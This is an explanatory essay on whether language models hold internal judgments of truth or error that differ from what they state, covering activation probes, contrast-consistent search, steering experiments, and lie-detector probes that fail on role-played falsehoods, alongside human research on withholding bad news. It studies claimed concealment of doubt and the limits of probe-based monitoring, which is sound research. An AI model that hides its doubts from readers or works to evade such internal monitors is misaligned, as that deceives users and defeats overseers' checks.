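# Whether language models hold an internal assessment that differs from their stated reports

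## What is compared, and what hiding a doubt would require

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing to predict the next word, then adjust it so that its continuations serve as answers, explanations or computer code. While producing an answer, the program computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that its users never see. In recent years, researchers have found that these numbers often carry information about whether an answer is right, including information that the answer leaves out. Some researchers conclude that models know more than they show, or even that they conceal what they know. Judging these claims requires some understanding of the measurements and a clear idea of what hiding a doubt involves.

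Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) provide a typical example in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, write out solutions to competition mathematics problems and rate its confidence in each on a scale up to 5. Correct solutions got an average rating of 4.87 and wrong ones 4.55, so the ratings gave readers little warning of errors. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict errors from the model's activations at the end of each solution, using 100 problems, and tested it on 200 others. Given one wrong and one correct solution, the classifier gave the wrong one the higher error score about 95% of the time. For 65% of the wrong solutions, the model stated a confidence of 4 or more while the classifier put the chance of an error above 50%.

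The question is whether the model doubted its answer and did not say so. Answering it means comparing a *report*, which is whatever the model states to its reader (an answer, a stated confidence, an explanation, an account of work done), with an *internal assessment*, a state inside the model that represents whether a claim or answer is right. Whether the classifier has found an internal assessment is part of the question.

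Researchers have made claims of this kind for several years. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that models sometimes encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one, according to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* by Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026). *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes a model's stated confidence as "a partial, lossy readout of a richer internal signal".

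### From text to activations to words

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of perhaps one thousand to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, a layer gathers information from the vectors at earlier tokens (an operation called attention), does some further computation on that token's vector separately, and adds the results to the vector. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states in many papers. By the upper layers, the vector at the last token carries much of what the network has computed from the whole preceding text, not just information about that token.

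After the last layer, the network uses the final vector to score every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. For each token it stores a list of numbers as long as the vector. It multiplies the vector with this list, number by number, and adds up the products to get the token's score, called its *logit*. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where zᵢ is the logit of token *i*. The program picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

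Much information is lost along this path. Villuri and colleagues work through the simplest case, a question that the model may answer only with YES or NO. The answer then depends on a single number, m = u·h, where h is the final vector and u is the difference between the stored lists for YES and for NO. If m is positive, the answer is YES. The many numbers in h are reduced to one, and the reader sees only its sign. Each step can lose information about whether the claim is true, and no step can add any. That information may be present in h but only faint in m, because u weights the wrong parts of h. Or m may be positive for both true and false claims and only somewhat larger for the true ones, so the answer is YES either way. An earlier layer may also carry information that later layers do not pass on.

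Longer answers leave more room to express doubt, since a model can write "I am not sure about the third step". But the network will produce those words only if its final vector gives their tokens high logits, and a signal of doubt in the activations does not raise those logits unless training has connected the two. Villuri and colleagues point out that in the final stage of training, people reward answers that are fluent, confident and agreeable, and nothing directly supervises the internal states. An internal assessment could therefore exist without appearing in the text, but it is still an open question whether one does and, if so, what keeps it out.

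### Probes, margins and two ways of scoring confidence

The classifier in the opening case was a *linear probe*. A researcher collects many answers, labels each as right or wrong, records the activations h, and fits a set of weights w and a constant b so that the formula

p(error) = σ(w·h + b)

comes out high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the activations consisted of just two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights 2 and −1 and b = 0, the sum would be 2.5 and the probe would put the chance of an error at 0.92. "Linear" means that the probe can do no more than take a weighted sum. The restriction is deliberate, because a more powerful classifier might work out for itself whether the answer is right, from raw material in the activations, when the researcher wants to know whether the network has already done so.

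The *answer margin*, called m in the YES-or-NO case, is the difference between the logits of two competing answers. If the logits are 7.1 for YES and 5.9 for NO, the margin is 1.2, the answer is YES, and the probability of YES is 0.77 when only those two tokens are considered. Computing the margin requires only the model's output logits, with no probe or training, so it is a useful baseline for a probe. If the margin ranks true and false claims as well as the probe does, reading the model's internal activations has added little.

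Researchers mostly use the *AUC*, also written AUROC, to measure how well a score separates right from wrong. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives two wrong answers error scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two right answers 0.7 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the probe's AUC is 0.75.

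*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. A forecaster is well calibrated at 80% if about eighty of every hundred statements made with 80% confidence turn out true. A language model's confidence may be an internal estimate or a stated one. *LLM Microscope* (2025) compares the two. It asks a model for a confidence score from 0 to 100, before the model answers in one version and afterwards in another, and trains a classifier on the model's activations to predict whether the answer is correct.

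A model's ratings can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated. A model that rated every right answer 4.9 out of 5 and every wrong one 4.8 would have a perfect AUC, because every right answer ranks above every wrong one, but anyone who took the ratings at face value would trust many wrong answers. The ratings in Yuan and colleagues' experiment showed this pattern to a small degree. Their AUC was 0.67, which is poor but better than guessing, so the ratings did contain some information about which answers were right, within a narrow band at the top of the scale.

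### How people keep bad news to themselves

The idea of hiding a doubt comes from human life, and the standard example is a subordinate speaking to a superior. An engineer who thinks a part may fail tells the manager that it is ready. The engineer knows that this report doesn't match the doubt, and keeps quiet about the doubt because the manager dislikes delays. Psychologists, organizational researchers and at least one economist have studied this behaviour, and their work is useful here mainly because it distinguishes things that the phrase "hiding a doubt" treats as one.

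Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser ran the best-known experiment in 1970. While their subjects were busy with a task, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was out of the room, should call home for either good news or bad news, depending on the version. The experimenters then left, and the missing participant, who was working with them, walked in. Head, Griffin and Bateman (1984), in *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News*, report that 35 of the 36 subjects told him there was a message. When the news was good, 82% added that it was good. When it was bad, 26% said so, even though he asked whether they knew anything more about the call. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* reports that, in a questionnaire, subjects in both versions said they were confident that they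 had understood the message and felt equally responsible for passing it on.

They could presumably have voiced it too, and a follow-up by Tesser, Rosen and Conlee in 1972 makes this close to certain. Subjects received news meant for one of two people who had left the waiting room, and the news was the same whichever of them came back. When the bystander came back, 85% of subjects told the news and whether it was good or bad. When the person concerned came back, every subject relayed good news but only half relayed bad news.

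Why people keep quiet is more contested. Tesser and Rosen listed half a dozen possible reasons, including guilt, the wish not to spoil the other person's mood and the fear of making a bad impression. Dibble's *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (2008) describes a 1987 experiment in which Bond and Anderson tried to distinguish private discomfort from public display. Participants had to give a test-taker a passing or failing result on what they took to be an intelligence test. Some believed that the test-taker could see them, and others believed that they were invisible. Participants who delivered a failing score and thought they were visible took the longest, and the other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. If sympathy had caused the delay, participants who thought they were invisible should also have hesitated to deliver a failing score.

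Dibble later found something different in *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (2017). Students imagined that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score and that the friend then contacted them in person, by text message or by email. Their reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale when it was a fail and 2.27 when it was a pass, and the channel made no difference. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did, and fear of making a bad impression did not predict it significantly. I would not read this as overturning the earlier result, since it concerns friends instead of strangers and relies on what people say they would feel, whereas Bond and Anderson timed what people did. On either account, people stay silent for a purpose.

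Employees stay silent partly because of how their organization works. Morrison and Milliken (2000) argue in *Organizational Silence* that managers' beliefs and a firm's structure can create a climate in which employees withhold concerns by default. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they say that 85% of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. Fear is one motive, and Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) observe in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* that silence can make good sense to an employee who expects the manager to react badly. Most of the 40 employees they interviewed had concerns they had not raised with their supervisors, and the third most common reason, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*, was the belief that speaking up would make no difference.

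*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how incentive pay meant to encourage effort can also push workers to conform, even when they have nothing to fear. It considers a firm that cannot measure its workers' results objectively and so relies on a supervisor's judgement. The supervisor can judge a worker's findings only against the supervisor's own opinion, so pay for good findings becomes, in practice, pay for agreement. A worker who can guess that opinion gains by leaning towards it. For this reason, a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest. Training that rewards a language model for answers people approve of creates a similar incentive, but that similarity does not establish that the model has an assessment of its own to misreport.

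### Four conditions

The engineer who hides a doubt meets four conditions, and anyone who claims that a model has hidden one should have to show that the model meets them too. Removing the conditions one at a time is the easiest way to see that they differ.

*Assessment* means that something in the speaker represents the claim as doubtful. A clerk who copies a wrong figure into a report without considering whether it is right has made a mistake but has no doubt to hide, so the other conditions don't apply. A classifier can predict a model's errors without detecting any such representation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that long solutions go wrong more often, as do solutions that a model writes with low token probabilities. A probe that detected only length would therefore still catch errors. To count as evidence of an assessment, the signal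 has to predict errors better than simple measures like these, and the case would be much stronger if the signal also affected what the model does.

*Conflict* means that the report conveys more assurance than the assessment supports. A wrong answer alone rarely meets this condition. A forecaster who believes rain is 70% likely and says so has hidden nothing if the day stays dry, and neither has an engineer who is sincerely sure that a faulty part is sound. Someone who must reply YES or NO, and leans towards YES by 55 to 45, reports that leaning accurately by saying YES, but the format leaves no way to express the doubt. This is why the ratings matter so much in Yuan and colleagues' case, although 4 out of 5 has no fixed meaning as a probability.

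The two sides of the conflict must also belong to the same speaker. According to The Decision Lab, after the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986, engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the chance of engine failure was between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, while the head of NASA told him it was 1 in 100,000. Somebody may well have softened the figures before they reached the head of NASA, but the difference does not show that he doubted his own figure.

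*Access* means that the speaker can report the state in question. A chess player's pulse might quicken whenever she blunders, even though she feels entirely confident in her move. Someone with a heart monitor could then predict her losses, but it would be odd to accuse her of hiding anything, because she cannot report what her body registers. A probe, like the heart monitor, takes its reading from outside, so its success is no evidence that the model could have given the same reading itself. An accurate statement of confidence does not prove access either, because a model might arrive at one by going over its written solution as any other reader would.

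*Purpose* means that the omission happens because of what it achieves. Suppose an accountant doubts one entry in a ledger but has to fill in a form that has only a box for the total. She knew of her doubt and could have mentioned it, and the completed form gives a false impression of certainty, yet nobody would call her deceitful if she did not think to add a note. Applying this condition to a model does not require assuming that it has wishes or fears. One can ask whether the omission depends on its effects, that is, whether the model would state the same assessment if candour carried no penalty or if training had rewarded it.

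Each condition calls for its own kind of test.

| Condition | Kind of test | Result that would count in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Train a probe on activations and compare it with predictors that use only the text, the difficulty of the question or the output scores; change the activations along the probe's direction (steering) | The probe does better, also on unfamiliar kinds of question, and the change affects behaviour |
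| Conflict | Compare internal with stated confidence on the same answers, or written reasoning with what in fact determined the answer | The report conveys assurance where the internal estimate is low |
| Access | Alter an internal state and ask the model about that state | The report changes with the state, and the visible text cannot account for the change |
| Purpose | Hold the question and the assessment steady and vary the reader, the reward or the form of the reply | The doubt appears in words once silence no longer brings an advantage |

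Bond and Anderson's experiment is a good model for testing whether an omission has a purpose, because it kept the bad news the same and changed only whether anyone was watching. If a verdict reaches the answer margin but is then lost because the margin is positive for every claim, the omission can be explained without assuming it has a purpose.

Researchers often use the word "concealment" for much less than all this. Villuri and colleagues use it when a probe can separate true claims from false ones but the answer margin cannot, so their definition concerns directions in a vector space. Yuan and colleagues define a "concealment gap" as the AUC of a probe minus the AUC of a classifier that sees only the text. On the first step of the written solutions, the AUCs were 0.79 and 0.59, and the difference of 0.20 is much of their basis for saying that the model "conceals what it knows". That gap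 is evidence about the model's assessment, and the ratings add evidence that the assessment conflicts with its reports. The experiments did not vary the reader or the reward. The researchers did alter activations along the error direction, but they measured whether the answers improved, not whether the stated confidence changed, so the question of access also remains open.

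## Reading a judgement of truth from a model's activations

Yuan and colleagues looked for signs of error in solutions that a model had written itself. Such experiments grew out of a simpler task, in which researchers show a model short statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and use classifiers, often successfully, to tell from its activations which ones are true. The condition of assessment requires that the model has made a judgement of truth. Whether it has depends on what the classifiers respond to, and the evidence on that is more mixed.

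### Building a truth probe

A researcher starts by collecting statements that are indisputably true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, generated many of theirs from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "x is larger than y". They kept these statements easy because they wanted to study how a model represents truth, and gaps in its knowledge would have made the results harder to interpret. They added negated versions ("is not in") and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or".

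True sentences tend to be likely sentences, so a probe could score well by detecting likely text instead of truth. Negated statements help to distinguish the two. LLaMA-2-70B, one of the Meta language models that Marks and Tegmark studied, assigns a higher probability to "France" than to any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", although "France" makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for the plain statements about cities and −0.63 for the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also built a control set of 10,000 texts that made no factual claim and ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely.

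Next, the researcher chooses a layer and a token. Because information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, most researchers read the activations at or near the end of a statement. To decide where to look, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and saved all the activations. They then reran the Chicago version many times, each time replacing the activations at one layer and one token with those from the Toronto version, and recorded how far the output moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

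Three groups of activations made a difference. One probably represented the city, and another could already be decoded directly into words like "true". The third was at the last word of the statement and its full stop, where the model could have gathered information about the whole claim. Marks and Tegmark took their readings from this third group. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, for example, they used layer 15 at the full stop.

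The researcher then fits the probe. The most common method, *logistic regression*, uses the formula of the error probe in the opening case, σ(w·h + b), for the probability p that a statement is true. A computer adjusts w and b to make the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as possible, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. This penalty is close to zero when the probe is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the probe approaches certainty in the wrong label.

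A *difference-of-means* probe needs no such search. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺ and those of the false statements to get μ⁻, and sets

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p(true) = σ(θ·h)

after subtracting the overall average from h. The vector θ is the *truth direction*: it points from the average false statement to the average true one.

The two methods can give different directions from the same data. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. A true statement adds (1, 0) to them and a false one subtracts it, while an unrelated property, such as the statement's length, adds c·(1, 1), where c varies between statements. True statements then have activations (1 + c, c) and false ones (−1 + c, c). If length is unrelated to truth, the difference of means is (2, 0), the direction in which truth moves the activations. But subtracting the second number from the first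 sorts the statements better, because it cancels c and always leaves 1 or −1. Logistic regression therefore tends towards the direction (1, −1). This direction sorts the statements perfectly, but adding it to a false statement's activations would change the apparent length as well as the apparent truth. For sorting statements of the same kind as the training set, Marks and Tegmark make a similar correction to their own probe by using σ(θ·Σ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the numbers vary together among statements with the same label.

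The last step is to test the probe on topics it has not seen, because a high score might otherwise reflect some quirk of the training topics. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell made this test central to *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They used about 6,000 statements on six topics, including animals, cities, chemical elements and inventions, and trained each probe on five topics before testing it on the sixth. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could do more than take a weighted sum. The activations came from two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, at five depths from the middle layer to the last.

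Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt this probe for the larger model LLaMA 30b and added a seventh topic. On topics left out of training, its accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capitals, against about 50% for guessing. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they kept the best of ten probes each time and the statements about capitals overlapped with those about cities. Even so, the activations clearly contained a signal that correlated with truth on several unrelated subjects.

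### Searching without labels

A probe trained on labels is most useful where people already know the answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had earlier proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method that needs no labels. CCS relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

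The researcher takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both versions, and the researcher records the activations of each. One group of texts always ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which would be easy to detect but says nothing about truth. To remove that difference, the researcher subtracts the average of all the Yes versions from each Yes version and treats the No versions in the same way. A linear probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for Yes and p⁻ for No, and the computer adjusts the probe to minimize

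L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

averaged over all the questions. The first term rewards consistency, because it is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes indecision. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25. The final probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, or 0.85 in the first case.

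This formula doesn't use the correct answers, so it doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and reported the more accurate one. Levinstein and Herrmann add that the probabilities are not degrees of belief, because moving a probe from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 always lowers the loss, however uncertain the model is.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions, from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. Across five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting those for bias towards one answer. This is a modest gain, and on one of the five models the method did slightly worse than the model's own answers. Logistic regression trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The averages exclude a sixth model because it had been trained on nine of the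 ten sets.

They also tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were hardly affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have represented correct answers that it did not give, though the false examples may not have misled it. Burns and colleagues mention in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have disturbed the output. The probe's accuracy also held up only in the first half of the network, which encodes the question. In the second half, which produces the answer, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

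The main objection to the method is that its loss does not refer to truth. Suppose each question comes with a named person's opinion. Whether an answer agrees with that person then changes between the Yes and No versions just as its truth does, so a probe that detected agreement could bring the loss close to zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) is the standard reference for the worry that the search finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", and that the method then assumes without argument that the next most prominent one is knowledge. In Levinstein and Herrmann's data, the subtraction did not work, and the probes consistently learned to detect which statement contained the negation.

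A probe that Burns and colleagues trained only on the sentiment of Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the various tasks, including some with quite different answer words. This supports the method, because a quirk of product reviews would be unlikely to carry over so well. But they also found that the direction in which the pairs differed most, identified without any consistency requirement, was nearly as accurate (70.1%). They took this as a sign that truth is prominent inside models. The result would be equally expected if the method works only when truth happens to be prominent, and a user without labels can't check whether it is. *Cluster-norm* proposes a further normalization step as a remedy.

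### Changing the activations

A probe reads the activations without affecting them, so even perfect accuracy doesn't establish whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Marks and Tegmark tested this by steering. They showed the model two labelled statements about Spanish words, then a new statement to label, such as a false claim about what a word means. While the model processed the new statement, they added the truth direction to the activations near the end of that statement, at a strength that would move the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one.

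They measured the result with D, the probability of the output "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over many statements:

effect = (D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. If D is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises D for the false statements to 0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.

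| Training data for the probe | Method | Effect on false statements, LLaMA-2-13B | Effect on false statements, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| City statements and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Likely and unlikely text without facts | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.68 |
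| Likely and unlikely text without facts | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 |

None of these probes was trained on statements about Spanish, yet a direction learned from statements about geography changed how the model labelled translations. The three methods that used city statements were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements as true or false, but in the smaller model their effects on the labels differed by a factor of more than two. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses a direction.

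The row for text without facts weakens the case that the direction represents truth. A direction that separates likely from unlikely text worked almost as well, although a probe using it did worse than chance at sorting true from false on some other sets of statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this direction worked because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so making a statement look likely is nearly the same as making it look true. The directions' effects differed more when they steered true statements towards false. In the larger model, the effect was 0.95 for the direction from city statements and 0.27 for the one from text without facts. The experiment gives good evidence that the model uses the direction, but weaker evidence that the direction encodes truth.

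### Negation and features that accompany truth

In their most damaging test, Levinstein and Herrmann took probes that judged scientific statements with 82% accuracy and gave them the negations of some of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy in the same layer fell to 37%, clearly worse than guessing. When they added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy rose only to 57%.

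A probe that had merely lost the signal would score about 50%. This probe scored below 50% on negated statements, so it was detecting something that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest a plausible candidate, the "close association" between terms such as Beijing and China. "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" both contain this association, but only the first is true.

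The reply is that the training data were at fault. *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that Azaria and Mitchell had trained only on affirmative statements. When Marks and Tegmark trained on statements about cities together with their negations, accuracy on negated Spanish statements improved. Model size mattered too. In LLaMA-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, whereas in the 70B version they separated along the same one. Larger models may well have a more general representation of truth than smaller ones. Probes trained on both kinds of comparison classified the Spanish statements with more than 95% accuracy in both models. These findings do not fully answer Levinstein and Herrmann, who had included some negations in their second attempt and used a model with about 30 billion parameters. But they also used a different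 kind of probe, an earlier generation of LLaMA and less tidy statements, any of which might explain the failure.

Their other objection is harder to answer with better data. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and such statements share many other properties: they can be checked online, appear in textbooks and are widely believed. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would pass every test that uses these statements. It would go wrong where the common belief is mistaken or nobody knows the answer, which is where people would most like to use it. Marks and Tegmark accept this and say their experiments cannot distinguish truth from closely related features such as "commonly believed".

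### Probes on a model's own answers

The statements in these experiments came from outside the model. To support a claim that a model doubted its own answer, a probe must work on answers the model produced. *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, tested whether a linear probe could predict if a model's free-form answers were right. It used four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families and ten sets of tasks, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and sentiment.

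The probe's performance depended heavily on which token it read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, a probe at the last token of the whole reply had an AUC of 0.71, while one at the last token of the answer itself had an AUC of 0.85. On mathematics, the figures were 0.74 and 0.92. A weak result may therefore only mean that the researcher probed the wrong token.

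These probes had been trained on the kind of task they judged. When Orgad and colleagues applied a probe to other tasks, the AUC was mostly above 0.5, but this was weak evidence for a general representation of truth because the probes rarely did better than a score from the output logits alone. The scoring was also lenient, since it counted a probe that ranked answers backwards on a new task as a success. Real transfer occurred mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" representations of truth rather than a universal one.

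They also used the probe to choose among 30 answers a model had generated to the same question. This raised accuracy on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions. The gains were largest where the model showed no preference for the correct answer, because it gave many different answers, split between a right and a wrong one, or was mostly wrong. In such cases, the activations contain information about which answer is right that the model's usual answer does not reflect. Some of the gain may come from the labels, since the probe had learned from answers to the same kind of question that were labelled correct or incorrect.

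They also trained probes to recognize how a model would behave if it answered a question repeatedly. The probes identified questions that drew many different answers with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but questions that kept drawing the same wrong answer with AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.67. Inconsistent answering seems to be much easier to detect in the activations than a consistent error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may have no internal doubt that its answer leaves out.

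What the probes detect may also depend on what the model knows. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) distinguishes two signals. One depends on the flow of information from the question to the answer, and is typical of questions that the model has the knowledge to answer, often about well-known people or things. The other comes from the generated answer itself, and is typical of questions beyond the model's knowledge. A probe might therefore detect the result of a comparison with stored facts when the model has the relevant knowledge, but only some pattern in what the model has just written when it doesn't.

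### How a truth direction could form in training

Ordinary language models aren't trained to sort statements into true and false, so it isn't obvious why they should have a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it helps them predict text, because false statements tend to occur together. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than others to go on to call the Earth flat, so a model that registers the first falsehood can predict the second better. In a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked events as having certainly happened or certainly not happened, 2.1% of the mentions were of events that had certainly not happened. Two mentions from the same article were both of that kind about twice as often as expected by chance. The effect is real but small, and it concerns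 events that an article mentions as not having happened, which isn't quite the same as an article making false claims.

To see whether this would be enough, they trained very small transformers on artificial sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute (as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British"). In a share ρ of the sequences, both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that knows all the facts can save some prediction error on the last token by working out from the first pair whether the sequence is truthful. With a very large number of possible attributes, the average saving is

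H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the sequences are truthful and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even at 99%, the models learned to distinguish true sequences from false ones. They memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps and at first predicted them even in false sequences. A linear probe could separate true and false sequences only after about 7,500 steps. Around the same time, the models began to give the memorized attribute a lower probability after a false first pair. Slightly larger transformers trained on simple English sentences went through the same two phases.

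Ravfogel and colleagues could trace the computation in the simplest version. The network looks up the attribute it has stored for the subject and subtracts the one that actually appears. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. The network then rescales every vector to a standard length, which magnifies the rest of a short vector, including the prediction for the next attribute. The next prediction is therefore more confident when the first subject-attribute pair is true. The rescaling also turns the difference in length into a difference in direction, which a linear probe can detect.

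Ravfogel and colleagues say this is probably only one of several ways such a direction can arise. They checked two consequences in Llama-3-8B, a model with ordinary training. Placing false sentences before a statement lowered the probability of its correct ending, by a factor of 4.55 in one comparison. Adding a multiple of μ⁺ − μ⁻ to the activations tended to raise that probability again.

In these artificial sequences, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe the truth that models encode as consistency with most training examples. If that is right, a misconception that dominates the training text would probably fall on the "true" side of the direction. This makes little difference on ordinary factual questions, and people also get many of their beliefs from what most sources say. But it limits the claim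 that a model encoded the right answer while giving a wrong one, because when a model repeats a popular error, its activations may well also represent that error as true.

Their explanation also addresses another objection, that truth directions respond to things that should not matter. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) applied three kinds of probe to four models and measured how the text before a statement changed its position along the direction. Relevant context moved statements as it should, but irrelevant context also had a sizeable effect. This could be expected if a network uses the direction partly to track whether the surrounding text is reliable. The paper also found evidence that partly answers the objection. Moving a premise along the direction also moved the conclusions that depended on it, so the models do seem to use these positions when combining statements,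 though not as consistently as a careful reasoner would.

More recent work on unfamiliar inputs is discouraging. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on transformed versions of the original statements and argues that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the resulting falsehoods.

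### Four criteria for a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann start by observing that a probe's accuracy is a property of the probe, so it doesn't by itself show that the model believes anything. They imagine a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of his uncle, who is always wrong. The man's forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on his uncle's opinions, but his uncle doesn't share them and invests his own money quite differently. Similarly, a probe may use information in the activations to correctly classify statements as true or false, even though those classifications play no part in what the model does.

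The philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three conditions for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition is easy to overlook. Doubt and certainty can both be mistaken, but fitting a probe to correct labels pushes the probe towards the right answer even where the model's own verdict, if it has one, is wrong.

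In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria, which they treat largely as matters of degree. *Accuracy* means the representation tracks the truth on subjects the model would be expected to know about. *Use* means the model relies on the representation to produce its output. *Coherence* means the representation's values for related statements are consistent, so that a statement and its negation do not both come out as probable. *Uniformity* means the same representation works across subjects. No single criterion is enough. For example, many structures in a large network will be roughly coherent but unrelated to truth, as the difficulties with CCS illustrate. Without uniformity, a model might still have beliefs in some sense, but a probe that worked on geography would reveal nothing about its beliefs on medical subjects.

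In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the main activations and on the output of single attention heads, the units within a layer that gather information from earlier tokens.

| Criterion | Mendozza and Søgaard's test or condition | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Linear probes on true and false statements | Strong in large models |
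| Use | Steering along the probe's direction | Reliably changes behaviour |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, also across datasets | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Training on diverse data | Directions consistent across subjects |

The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts. One of these is minimal functionalism, which counts a state as a belief if it plays the right role in a system. Someone who thinks belief requires more, such as conscious conviction, could accept every result in the table and still reject the conclusion.

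The finding on uniformity is compatible with the results of Orgad and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict. Orgad and colleagues trained each probe on a single task, so it picked up whatever separated right from wrong answers on that task. A probe trained on many subjects has to find something they share. A common direction may exist in the activations even though training on one subject rarely finds it, and Marks and Tegmark saw the same thing on a smaller scale when they added negations. The tasks also differ, since a simple factual statement is easier to judge than a model's own answer to a mathematics problem.

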